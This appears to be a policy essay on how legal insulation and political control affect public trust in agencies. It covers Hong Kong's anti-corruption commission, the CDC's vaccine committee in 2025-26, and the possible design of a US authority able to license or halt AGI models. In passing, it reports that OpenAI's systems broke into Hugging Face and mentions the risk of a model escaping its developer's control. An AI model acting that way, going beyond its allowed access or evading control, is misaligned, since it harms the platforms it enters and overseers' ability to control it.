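Governments are badly placed to investigate corruption because their own officials are often the suspects. Hong Kong's British rulers created the Independent Commission Against Corruption in 1974 after a major scandal. Until then, the anti-corruption office had been part of a notoriously corrupt police force. The law insulated the new commission only in part. Its commissioner answered to the colonial governor, and since the 1997 handover to China has answered to the chief executive, who heads the Hong Kong government. The commission can investigate, but the secretary for justice decides whom to prosecute.

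The commission worked to win public support from the start, with a community relations department, media programmes and face-to-face education. From 1992 to 2019 it surveyed about 1,500 randomly chosen residents a year. The share who thought corruption was common fell from 56% in 1993 to 26% in 2019, and the share who had come across it fell from 9% to 1.6%. In 2019 there were mass protests against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and the government's rating was at a record low. Yet a record 81% of residents said that year that they would report corruption to the commission.

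In its surveys from 1994 to 2009, the commission asked residents whether its powers were too large and whether it needed more outside supervision. An analysis of the answers found that people who thought the commission effective were more likely to want limits on it, presumably because an effective investigator with few constraints can be alarming. But this was mostly true of residents who thought the government was clean. Those who believed that corruption was widespread in government departments were much less willing to restrain the commission, even if they thought it very effective.

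Before the 1997 handover, the link between how effective people thought the commission was and how much they wanted to restrain it showed no distinguishable difference by their opinion of the government. Afterwards, as residents worried more about political influence from Beijing, the link came to depend on that opinion. A similar pattern appeared in people's willingness to report corruption. Each extra point they gave the commission on a five-point effectiveness scale made residents who distrusted the government's integrity 6.5 percentage points more likely to say they would report corruption, compared with 2.7 percentage points for everyone else.

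The researchers conclude that people will tolerate the commission's overreach when they distrust the government. The answers fit that conclusion, but the survey did not describe an abuse of power and ask whether people accepted it. A resident who saw no need for more supervision may have thought the commission never overreached. The commission also ran the surveys itself, and some people may have hesitated to tell a body with investigative powers that they distrusted it.

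In an independent 2020 survey by Xiao, Scott and Gong, 47% of respondents said that the government's handling of the 2019 protests had changed their view of the government a great deal, and only 16% said it had changed their view of the commission that much. Of those who trusted the commission, 40% did not trust the government. This is the clearest exception to the German and Spanish evidence that distrust spreads from one institution to the rest. The commission may have avoided this distrust because it had visibly acted against the people whom the public distrusted. It arrested a former chief secretary, Rafael Hui, who went to prison, and charged a former chief executive, Donald Tsang, whose conviction a court later overturned.

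None of this shows that legal insulation raised trust. The commission reported to the head of an unpopular government throughout, so its reputation rested on what it did in practice. Trust may also have strengthened its independence in practice. When the government was unpopular, the commission opened more investigations in years when its own support was high. But this comparison covers only a few years in each group, and the number of complaints also changed.

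Similar agencies elsewhere have depended on public support to survive. In Indonesia, prosecutors dropped most of the charges against members of the anti-corruption commission after a public outcry. When Latvia's prime minister tried to remove the head of its anti-corruption bureau, citizens and independent media defended the bureau. Lithuania's anti-corruption service, which had a reputation for secrecy and had made few allies, raided the offices of leading politicians before the 2004 elections, and its director resigned under pressure. Public support does not always protect an agency, though. In 2019 Indonesia's parliament put the commission under a supervisory board and made its staff civil servants, despite large student protests.

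### Reading one text, and living with an agency for years

The Hong Kong surveys cover nearly three decades but have no control group. The experiments do, but because participants read a short description and the whole experiment lasts a few minutes, it can show whether a fact about independence changes a first impression but not easily whether the change lasts. In Ehrmann's experiment on the ECB, the effect of learning the inflation target soon faded. Burnitt and colleagues contacted their participants again after three days, but asked them about orange juice rather than trust.

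When an effect is small, its long-run size depends heavily on how quickly it fades. Suppose that trust in an agency rises by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale each time it resists a minister, too little for most surveys to detect. Twenty such episodes raise trust by a full point if none of the gain fades, but if half the accumulated gain fades before each new episode, the total never exceeds 0.1 points. A single experiment that finds almost no effect is compatible with either outcome.

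A vignette also leaves out most of what could make insulation valuable. The Slovak and Finnish respondents never learned whether anyone fell ill from aged meat. If an agency gives in to a parliament and people are poisoned, or resists and turns out to be right, the public can judge its independence by the result, as Germans seem to have judged the Bundesbank. The experiment kept the advice and its consequences the same, so it measured only people's reaction to independence itself, which was close to zero. Any benefit from better decisions would take years to appear, and only if people connected those decisions with the agency's independence.

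However, vignettes may exaggerate how much people notice. Participants read a clear account of who pressed whom and what the agency did, while in daily life people hear fragments of it among other news, often with the president's name attached. If participants did not rate an agency lower after being told plainly that it had surrendered its independence, people who half-hear the same thing seem unlikely to do so, unless a party or newspaper they trust tells them to be angry. A better test would follow the same people for several years while politicians took control of a real agency, and would ask about the agency's competence as well as its independence.

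## The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention under closer political control

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the US government's main public health agency. It tracks outbreaks and recommends which vaccines people should have, and doctors, insurers and state governments rely on its advice. In 2025 politicians took closer control of it. Pollsters asked about the agency before and afterwards, although they questioned different people each time. The CDC lost some of its insulation, whereas most of the evidence on central banks and courts comes from bodies that gained or kept theirs.

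### Protection by custom

The CDC has never been formally independent. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary is a cabinet member, and the president can dismiss the CDC's director at will.

The CDC's distance from politics came mostly from custom. *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026) explains that since 1964 all US vaccine policy had gone first to an outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. Its members studied the research and voted on who should get each vaccine, and the CDC's director considered their advice before deciding. The health secretary chose the members, so a secretary who wanted different advice could seek new ones.

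Over time, Congress attached legal consequences to the committee's advice. *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (Your Local Epidemiologist) lists federal laws on private insurance, veterans' benefits and free vaccines for children that depend on the committee's recommendations.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had publicly questioned vaccines for two decades, became health secretary in February 2025. In June he removed all 17 members of the committee, which he called a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", and replaced them within about two days. TechTarget's *47% of patients trust CDC, down from start of RFK Jr. tenure* describes the new members as typically more sceptical of vaccines.

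The White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025, less than a month after she took office. She later told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied. Jim O'Neill, Kennedy's deputy, then ran the agency as acting director. By July 2026 the president had nominated Erica Schwartz to lead it.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the childhood vaccine schedule, which the government said included more vaccines than other countries' schedules. O'Neill approved a shorter schedule on 5 January 2026. It no longer recommended that all children be vaccinated against hepatitis A and B, rotavirus, influenza, meningococcal disease and respiratory syncytial virus, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public trust in CDC wanes in wake of vaccine schedule changes*. Together with changes that began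 in October, this cut the number of diseases on the routine schedule from 17 to 11. Kennedy did not submit the new schedule to the committee, even though he had chosen its members.

On 16 March, after the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the shorter childhood vaccine schedule, 13 of the committee's 15 appointments and all the votes it had taken since Kennedy replaced its members, according to Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026). The government had argued that the committee was "purely advisory", but Murphy ruled that the law, and not only custom, required the CDC to consult it before changing the schedule. He also found that the new committee was not fairly balanced, as the law requires, and that at most six members had meaningful experience in vaccines. Truthout's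 *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks* quotes him describing the established way of making these decisions as "a method scientific in nature and codified into law".

His order is provisional. The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, as Siri, a lawyer who opposed the old committee, points out in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*. At the appeal hearing in October 2026, one judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order rested on (Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). The health department then began seeking nominations for new members. The committee had not met since December 2025, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in tdefender, an outlet of Children's Health Defense, a campaign group that tried to join the lawsuit.

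The committee's absence affects insurance coverage. Insurers do not have to cover a new influenza vaccine, which regulators approved in August, until the committee recommends it. Meanwhile, Trump has issued an executive order calling for further changes to the childhood vaccination schedule, including splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three.

### Three years of polls

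KFF, a health policy research organisation, regularly asks Americans how much they trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. The table shows the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The most recent poll asked instead about health information in general.

| KFF poll | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 63% | 88% | 40% |
| April 2025 | 59% | 70% | 51% |
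| September 2025 | 50% | 64% | 39% |
| January 2026 | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| July 2026 (health information) | 51% | 58% | 49% |

Between the first two polls, trust in the CDC shifted with the party in the White House, as trust in the Federal Reserve usually does. WYDaily (2025), a Virginia news site, reported that Democrats' trust had fallen by 18 points and Republicans' had risen by 11, leaving overall trust only 4 points lower. At the time of the second poll, Kennedy had been in office for about two months and the old committee was still in place. More than half of the 33-point fall in Democrats' trust between 2023 and January 2026 therefore came before he removed it. Democrats were reacting to who was in charge, though some may already have expected him to interfere.

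By September 2025 Republicans' trust had dropped by 12 points, to slightly below its level under President Biden. Party loyalty does not explain this drop, since their own party still ran the agency. Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years* reports that independents' trust had also fallen, from 61% two years earlier to 47%. The shorter schedule cannot have caused these losses, because the CDC did not adopt it until the following January.

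The removal of the committee and the dismissal of Monarez came between the April and September polls. So did other controversies, and in September Trump and Kennedy warned pregnant women against the painkiller Tylenol, claiming a link with autism. Kennedy had also been telling the public that the CDC's advisers served the drug companies. Republicans who believed him had a reason to distrust the agency, even if they were glad that he was now running it. In the European food safety experiment, a parliament's public objection lowered the agency's standing whether or not the agency gave in. An attack from an agency's own political superior might do at least as much damage.

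The figures for each party are imprecise. KFF (2026) interviewed 1,426 adults in January 2026, with a margin of error of 3 points for the whole sample and 6 points for each party. If the other polls were about as large, a change in one party's trust has to exceed roughly 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise and the fall in Republicans' trust were both slightly larger than that, but their 4-point recovery between September 2025 and January 2026 was smaller. By July the recovery had reached 10 points, but the July poll asked about health information in general, so the change of question may account for part of it.

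### Republicans and the pandemic

The biggest change in the KFF series happened before political control tightened. In March 2020, 85% of adults, including 90% of Republicans, trusted the CDC to provide reliable information about the coronavirus, according to a KFF news release. By September 2023, only 40% of Republicans trusted its information about vaccines. The two polls asked different questions, and Hamel and Kearney (2026) warn in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* that the wording varies over the series, but this is unlikely to account for a fall of 50 points.

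During those three and a half years, the vaccine committee was in place and scientists ran the agency. The CDC also advised on masks, schools and vaccination, and its advice visibly burdened many people. Republicans could not vote out the officials responsible, so their reaction fits the prediction that losers resent an insulated agency. Party loyalty could also explain it, because Biden was president for most of the period and opinion of the pandemic had become partisan. Either way, the agency's reputation suffered among half the country even though custom protected the committee's work.

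Overall trust fell by 22 points from 2020 to 2023 and by another 16 from 2023 to January 2026. Attributing the whole decline to political control would count the earlier losses twice, once as a result of the pandemic and again as a result of Kennedy.

### A second poll that disagrees about Republicans

*One Year In* (2026), a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, a health charity, shows a much sharper fall. The pollsters interviewed 3,343 adults in March 2025 and 2,205 a year later. The second round began three days after Murphy's ruling.

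| Share who trust health recommendations | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, all adults | 77% | 50% |
| CDC, Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| CDC, independents | 77% | 47% |
| CDC, Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| State health departments, all adults | 80% | 66% |
| Local health departments, all adults | 82% | 70% |

Trust in the CDC stayed between 74% and 78% in the Harvard polls from 2022 to 2025, so the break in 2025 is much clearer than in KFF's figures. Part of the difference comes from question wording. Harvard asks about health recommendations and counts people who trust them "somewhat", while KFF usually asks about vaccine information and counts people with "a fair amount" of trust. In 2023, before the changes, Harvard's figure was already about 15 points higher than KFF's.

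Wording explains less well why the polls disagree about which party trusts the CDC more. In Harvard's spring 2026 poll, Democrats trusted the CDC half as much as Republicans did, while KFF found slightly more trust among Democrats both before and after. The topic of the questions could matter, since a Republican may welcome the administration's new dietary advice and still doubt the CDC on vaccines. However, KFF also asked about health information in general in July 2026, and 58% of Democrats trusted the CDC, compared with 49% of Republicans. People may answer differently when asked about "recommendations", which the new leadership makes, than about "information", which they may associate with the agency's staff, but nobody has tested that explanation.

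The disagreement matters because party loyalty could explain much of the change in Harvard's figures, where Democrats lost trust in an agency that Republicans now control. In KFF's figures, trust in 2026 is low in both parties. In both series, only about half the public trusted the CDC by 2026, Democrats' trust had fallen a long way, and Republicans' trust had not risen nearly enough to offset the drop.

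### Control, policy or the people in charge

State and local health departments provide a rough comparison, because Kennedy does not run them. In the Harvard poll, trust fell by 14 points for state departments, 12 for local departments and 27 for the CDC. About half of the CDC's loss may therefore reflect something that affected public health agencies generally. That estimate is too high if distrust of the CDC spread to the local departments that pass on its advice. The other half covers everything that set the CDC apart that year, such as the committee, budget cuts and Kennedy himself.

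The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves vaccines, also answers to Kennedy, but it does not set the vaccination schedule, and the committee he replaced advises the CDC. KFF found that trust in the FDA's vaccine information fell from 61% in September 2023 to 57% in April 2025, and 51% trusted its health information in July 2026. The corresponding figures for the CDC were 63%, 59% and 51%. If replacing the committee had itself done much damage, trust in the CDC should have fallen much further than trust in the FDA. The similar figures suggest that the public was judging the government's health leadership as a whole, although the FDA had its own controversies and many people may not distinguish the two agencies.

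Some poll questions relate more closely to insulation. In the Harvard poll, 68% agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations, and 60% that officials made too many decisions without following standard processes (HealthDay's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026)). But 66% also said that the agencies had the wrong priorities, and 61% that they had cut programmes too much, so the answers may reflect dislike of the administration's health policy rather than objections to political control.

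In January 2026, KFF also asked whether federal health agencies act independently, "without interference from outside interests". Only 34% had at least some confidence that they do. Democrats were more confident (41%) than Republicans (33%), the opposite of the pattern expected if people had been thinking of interference by the president. Many respondents may have had drug companies in mind, the kind of interference Kennedy said he was ending. In April, when KFF asked about the CDC by name, 40% of the public were confident in its independence.

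KFF also asked about the shorter schedule, which Kennedy had predicted would "rebuild trust in public health". Of the half of adults who had heard about it, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less, 14% said more, and 33% said it made no difference. That is roughly 28% of all adults reporting a loss of trust and 7% a gain. Yet the share who trusted the CDC fell by only 3 points between September and January, within the margin of error. Many of those who reported losing trust had probably lost it already, or still had "a fair amount". People are also poor judges of what changed their minds, and the question gave critics of the schedule a chance to complain.

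Their complaint may have been about the vaccine recommendations themselves. In the same poll, 70% of adults were confident that the hepatitis B vaccine is safe for children, and 65% were confident that the flu vaccine is. The poll came soon after the CDC stopped recommending either vaccine for every child. A parent who trusts a vaccine has a reason to distrust an agency that stops recommending it, whoever made the decision. If the old committee had voted for the same change after a year of public hearings, some of these people would have trusted the CDC less anyway.

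If losing insulation itself lowers trust, rather than only the new policy, it should do so even among people who wanted a shorter schedule. None of these polls gives trust figures for that group. The nearest substitute is Republicans, 65% of whom supported a reduction in the Harvard poll, but the evidence about them conflicts. Their trust rose by 4 points between the two Harvard polls and fell by 8 between KFF's polls of April 2025 and January 2026. Latin Americans had less confidence in courts after governments purged the judges, but that finding also doesn't separate objections to the purge from objections to the rulings that followed.

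Murphy's ruling is a limited test of whether trust recovers when political control is loosened. It restored the old schedule in March 2026 and confirmed that the CDC must consult its advisers, yet KFF found that trust in July was much the same as in January. Few people may have noticed the ruling, and it hardly restored the old arrangement, since it left the agency without a working committee. If Kennedy appoints a new committee that courts accept, Democrats may still distrust it because he chose it. If a later Democratic secretary replaces that committee, Republicans would have the same reason to distrust the new one.

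## Which pattern an authority over AGI would follow

No country has an authority over AGI, so nobody can poll the public about one. We can only infer how people would treat it from how they have treated other public bodies, which varies with what those bodies do. An authority that only published safety standards might stay as obscure as a food agency. One that switched off a chatbot with millions of users would draw the kind of attention the ECB drew in Greece.

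### What the proposals would have it do

The most sweeping American plan is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw systems powerful enough to destroy humanity or take away human control. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's permission to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and its staff would inspect them before release. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

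Other plans in Congress are narrower. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a House bill that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development. Stan reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

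In October Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, circulated its own draft bill. Outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could stop a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing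 House bill.

The Sanders bill and Anthropic's draft both give the main power to a department under a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at will, so neither relies on an insulated agency.

Some proposals go beyond regulation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI and would share the benefits among its members. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could steer AI through computing power, because AI chips are easy to count and few companies make them. An authority that controlled the chips would also have to decide who gets them.

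### Seven tasks and their closest cases

Three features seem to have shaped how the public treated earlier bodies: whether people could see success, whether the losers were visible, and whether political parties took sides. The table applies these features to each task. The answers are judgements, since no authority has yet carried out any of these tasks for AGI.

| Task | Can the public see success? | Are losers visible? | Would parties take sides? | Closest case |
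|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set safety thresholds | Rarely | Hardly | Not at first | European Food Safety Authority |
| License models | Partly | Some, such as refused companies | Probably | European Medicines Agency |
| Inspect companies | Yes, if it publishes its findings | Mainly the companies | Less likely | Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission |
| Halt a model | No | Yes, its users | Yes | ECB and Greek banks, 2015 |
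| Allocate computing power | Partly | Yes, whoever is refused | Probably | ECB bond purchases |
| Run a state project | Only if it is not secret | Yes, rival companies and their workers | Yes | US Environmental Protection Agency |
| Share out gains | Yes | Yes, whoever pays or gets less | Yes | ECB, as savers in creditor countries saw it |

Setting safety thresholds is the most technical task. A rule that a model must fail at least 99 of 100 attempts to plan a cyberattack would interest few people outside the industry. Insulating the body that wrote the rule would probably change public trust very little, as in the EFSA experiment, though attacks from politicians could still lower trust.

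People would notice licensing because they would use the models that passed. The German vaccine experiment suggests that a thorough procedure would earn trust here, up to a point. Licensing would also make the authority answerable for the models it approved, and voters could reasonably ask why it had approved one that later caused a serious accident.

Inspection looks like the most promising way to build trust. If inspectors caught a company concealing a security breach, the public would see both the success and the culprit, and Hong Kong's commission built its reputation on cases where both were visible. But inspectors get credit only if people hear about their findings. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which might have good reasons to keep it secret.

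The effect of a halt on public trust would depend on its timing. Stopping the training of a model that nobody has used would anger the developer and its investors, while withdrawing a released model would anger the people who rely on it, just as closing the banks angered people in Greece. An authority that cared about its reputation would therefore prefer to intervene early, when it has the least evidence that the model is dangerous.

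Allocating computing power and sharing out gains are distributive choices. If an authority controls enough chips to train ten large models a year and receives thirty applications, it must reject twenty applicants, who can all name the ones that won. A state project would create a different problem, because people would probably associate it with the president who launched it, as Democrats did with the EPA's case for spraying.

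Politicians are unlikely to hand over all seven tasks. A minister would rather announce a dividend from AI profits in person and leave an agency to announce that a popular model is being shut down. If governments follow Machiavelli's advice in this way, an insulated authority will end up with the tasks that earn the least trust.

The parties have not yet taken fixed positions on AI. House Democrats rejected the June audit bill within hours despite its bipartisan sponsors, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Trump has dismissed calls to slow the technology down as "negative forces". But Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that lawmakers of both parties responded with alarm to recent warnings from researchers. Democrats won majorities in Congress in the November midterms and may now investigate AI companies' dealings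 with the president, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) suggests. If AI oversight becomes part of that fight, even an authority that only sets thresholds could become a partisan symbol.

### Whether a US authority could have for-cause protection

Two Supreme Court rulings of 29 June 2026 largely settle which pattern a US authority over AGI would follow. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts started from the constitution's statement that the executive power belongs to "a President". He reasoned that officials who carry out the law use the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them to answer to voters for what they do. He added that when the government uses power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

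Roberts then identified three of the Federal Trade Commission's powers as executive: writing rules with the force of law, enforcing them through its own hearings and orders, and suing companies in federal court. An AGI authority would need at least one of these powers for almost any important action. Binding safety thresholds are rules, a licence refusal is an order, and even the weak halting power in Anthropic's draft depends on going to court. Congress therefore almost certainly cannot give for-cause protection to the heads of a US authority that licenses or halts models.

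One of the two gaps the majority left concerns bodies without executive power. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate. An AGI inspectorate that studied models, reported to Congress and gave no orders might therefore keep its protection, though nobody has tested this. If it could force companies to open their data centres, a challenger would argue that it was enforcing the law against private parties, and would have a good chance of winning.

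The other exception is for functions that American governments have traditionally kept outside the president's control. The Supreme Court applied it to the Federal Reserve on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Roberts traced the Fed's independence back to the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 with directors who answered to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton had argued that "suspicion" of political manipulation would damage the bank's credit. Roberts wrote that, for the same reason, the appearance of independence matters to the Fed as well as actual independence.

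*Cook* also shows what for-cause protection requires. Before dismissing a governor, the president must tell her the charges and give her a chance to answer them. The misconduct must be serious, and its connection with her duties matters. Without such limits, Roberts reasoned, a governor would vote knowing that any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removing her. An official who can license or halt AI models would face the same pressure, but her office would have no history comparable to the Federal Reserve's.

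The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far and suggests that courts may look for founding-era precedents when judging other agencies. The nearest precedent for an AGI authority may be the board that granted the first US patents under a 1790 law. The president could dismiss all of its members, who were the secretary of state, the secretary of war and the attorney general, so it would not support insulating an AGI authority from the president.

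If Congress placed the authority inside the Fed, adding AI licensing to the Fed's duties could weaken its governors' protection from dismissal without extending that protection to the new authority. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that the justices left open how much executive power the Fed may hold while its governors are protected. The Court has already ruled that the president can dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, even though the bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve System.

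Congress has other tools. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, requirements for more than a simple majority, and quorum rules, which stop an agency from acting when too few members are in office. Suppose an AGI board has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to halt a model. The president's allies cannot use a halt to punish an unpopular company without a vote from the other party. But the rule does not prevent political inaction, because the president can dismiss the two opposition members, leaving too few votes to halt any model.

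A different default would give the president a reason to keep the board full. If no company could release a powerful model without four votes in favour, emptying the board would block every new release, including those from companies he likes. But a dispute over appointments could also hold up harmless products for months.

Anthropic's draft relies on the courts for insulation from politics, since federal judges serve for life. It would make a politically motivated halt difficult, because a judge would have to agree that the danger was real, but it would not help if a commerce secretary never asked a judge for a halt.

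The Bank of the United States is also a warning about public opinion. President Andrew Jackson could not control the Second Bank, the successor to the one Hamilton designed, because the president appointed only 5 of its 25 directors. In 1832 he vetoed a renewal of its charter, saying that it served the rich at the expense of farmers and labourers. Roberts writes that the bank's independence led to its downfall, and cites the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who observed that "the common people" rallied round the president. Jackson easily won re-election. Politicians may have exaggerated the bank's faults, but voters evidently did not value its insulation enough to save it.

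### How insulated the existing bodies are

The bodies that now oversee advanced AI have little insulation from politics. The European AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024 as part of its own staff, comes closest to being a regulator with the power to halt AI. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models from August 2026, and can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. National governments may not instruct the Commission, so a French or German minister cannot order the AI Office to spare a domestic company. But the commissioners can direct the office like any other department. A separate EU agency would be more independent of them but probably less powerful, because the EU's Court of Justice has long limited how much discretion the Commission can give agencies.

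The UK AI Security Institute has even less formal independence. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models that companies agree to share. No statute gives it the power to demand access or stop a release. Its reputation for technical skill may give it some independence in practice, much as custom once did for the CDC's vaccine committee. A minister could end that independence as easily as Kennedy ended the committee's.

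The president directly controls the White House arrangements. In late September 2026 the heads of several technology companies signed an accord promising to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He wrote in his announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), that it would report to his chief of staff and to "the President of the United States (ME!)".

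The Force is a coordinating group with no new powers. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the government is not presenting the Force as a conventional regulator. Its charter is to review how agencies learn about AI breaches and recommend a better response under existing law. It has 120 days to advise on the government's role in AI, so its report is due in early February 2027 if that period began with the announcement.

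*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is a member too. Until June, he could legally have told the president that the commission made its own decisions.

On 5 November the Justice Department added a task force under two officials who report to the attorney general. It will pursue foreign governments and criminals who misuse American AI, and it seems to have no mandate to supervise the companies' own research. These arrangements could still win trust, particularly among the president's supporters, but probably in the way the CDC under Kennedy won it among some Republicans. The name "Super Intelligence Force" may add to the effect, since half the respondents to a survey about it might answer according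 to their opinion of Trump.

### What people say about oversight of AI

Surveys find strong support for oversight of AI and much less confidence in the people who would carry it out. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, published a survey of about 3,500 UK residents. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm. About three-quarters wanted government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

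An earlier round of the same survey, published in 2023, asked more directly who should be most responsible for making sure that AI is safe. The most popular answer, chosen by about 40%, was an independent regulator. People aged 18 to 24 were the age group most likely to choose the companies that develop AI, while few people over 55 did. This age gap could matter for an authority that halts a popular model, since younger people also use chatbots more.

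Americans are more sceptical of both government and companies. In a Pew report from April 2025, about six in ten US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and nearly as many had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In spring 2025, Pew also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI well. In the typical country a little over half did, while Americans were almost evenly divided. Republicans had more trust than Democrats, as one would expect a few months after Trump's inauguration.

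Gallup's 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national security, came closest to measuring public views on insulation. Eight in ten respondents wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. About seven in ten chose independent experts to test AI systems, more than chose the government or the companies.

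These answers favour independence, but "independent experts" may mean people who do not work for the companies, and respondents may not have considered whether a president can dismiss them. KFF's question about federal health agencies was ambiguous in the same way because it asked about "outside interests". Gallup also asked about unnamed experts, who have no record and have made no unpopular decisions. All of these surveys came before July 2026, when OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident may have raised support for oversight without changing whom people want to do it.

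Support for a power in general may also be a poor guide to support for its use. A British respondent who wants regulators to be able to stop a harmful product probably has an obviously harmful one in mind. It is less clear whether she would approve if they stopped a product that she used every day and had never seen go wrong.

### A popular model, halted for a year

Suppose a US authority halts a widely used model after the authority's tests suggest the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company disagrees with the tests. The halt lasts a year, and no disaster happens.

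To see what the public can learn from that year, suppose a citizen thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model left running has a 50% chance of causing a disaster within the year, and a safe one has none.

| What happens | Chance if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is safe | Her belief afterwards that it was dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority halts the model, no disaster | 100% | 100% | 20% |
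| Model keeps running, no disaster | 50% | 100% | 11% |
| Model keeps running, disaster | 50% | 0% | 100% |

A citizen who doubts the authority will be just as doubtful after a quiet year under the halt, because the year would have been equally quiet whether the authority was right or wrong. Only a disaster could have proved the danger, and the halt removed the chance of one. But everyone can see the losses the halt caused.

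Evidence could come from abroad. If a foreign company runs a very similar model for a year without an accident, the citizen's estimate falls to 11% and the halt looks like a mistake. If the foreign model causes a disaster, the authority looks prescient. This happened to the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1960s, when its reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide. She became a national hero only after thousands of babies in Europe and elsewhere had been born with severe defects. If every country had refused the drug, few people would have heard of her.

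The people who resent the halt are easy to identify. A small firm may have built its customer service on the model, and a blind user may have relied on it to read her mail. The developer's employees would see the value of their shares fall. The people the halt saved, if there were any, cannot know it, so they will not write to their representatives.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the halt might affect trust. Of every 100 adults, 35 trust the authority beforehand, 25 distrust it and 40 have no view, so net trust is +10. After the halt, 12 users of the model come to distrust the authority, 8 of whom had no view and 4 of whom trusted it. Three people who worry about AI move from having no view to trusting it. Now 34 trust the authority and 37 distrust it, so net trust is −3. The share who trust it has barely changed, and most of the new distrust comes from people who previously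 had no view.

Politicians could blame the authority or the president. A senator from the developer's home state who voted to create the authority could still accuse it of destroying jobs. Anyone worried about China could say that the authority gave a rival a year's head start, which fits Clayton's own view that "the risk of not being first is high". The opposition could ask why the president let the company release a dangerous model.

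Before *Slaughter*, the president could have attacked the authority and pointed out that he had no power to overrule it, much as he could use Powell as a scapegoat. Now he can dismiss its members, so informed voters can hold him responsible for leaving the halt in place. But if he dismisses them and a disaster follows, he will be responsible for that too. He may well criticise the halt loudly and leave it in place, which would do him little harm but hurt the authority a good deal. The results from Normaltown and Zurich suggest that this would shift some of the blame away from him, though less if voters believe he could have acted.

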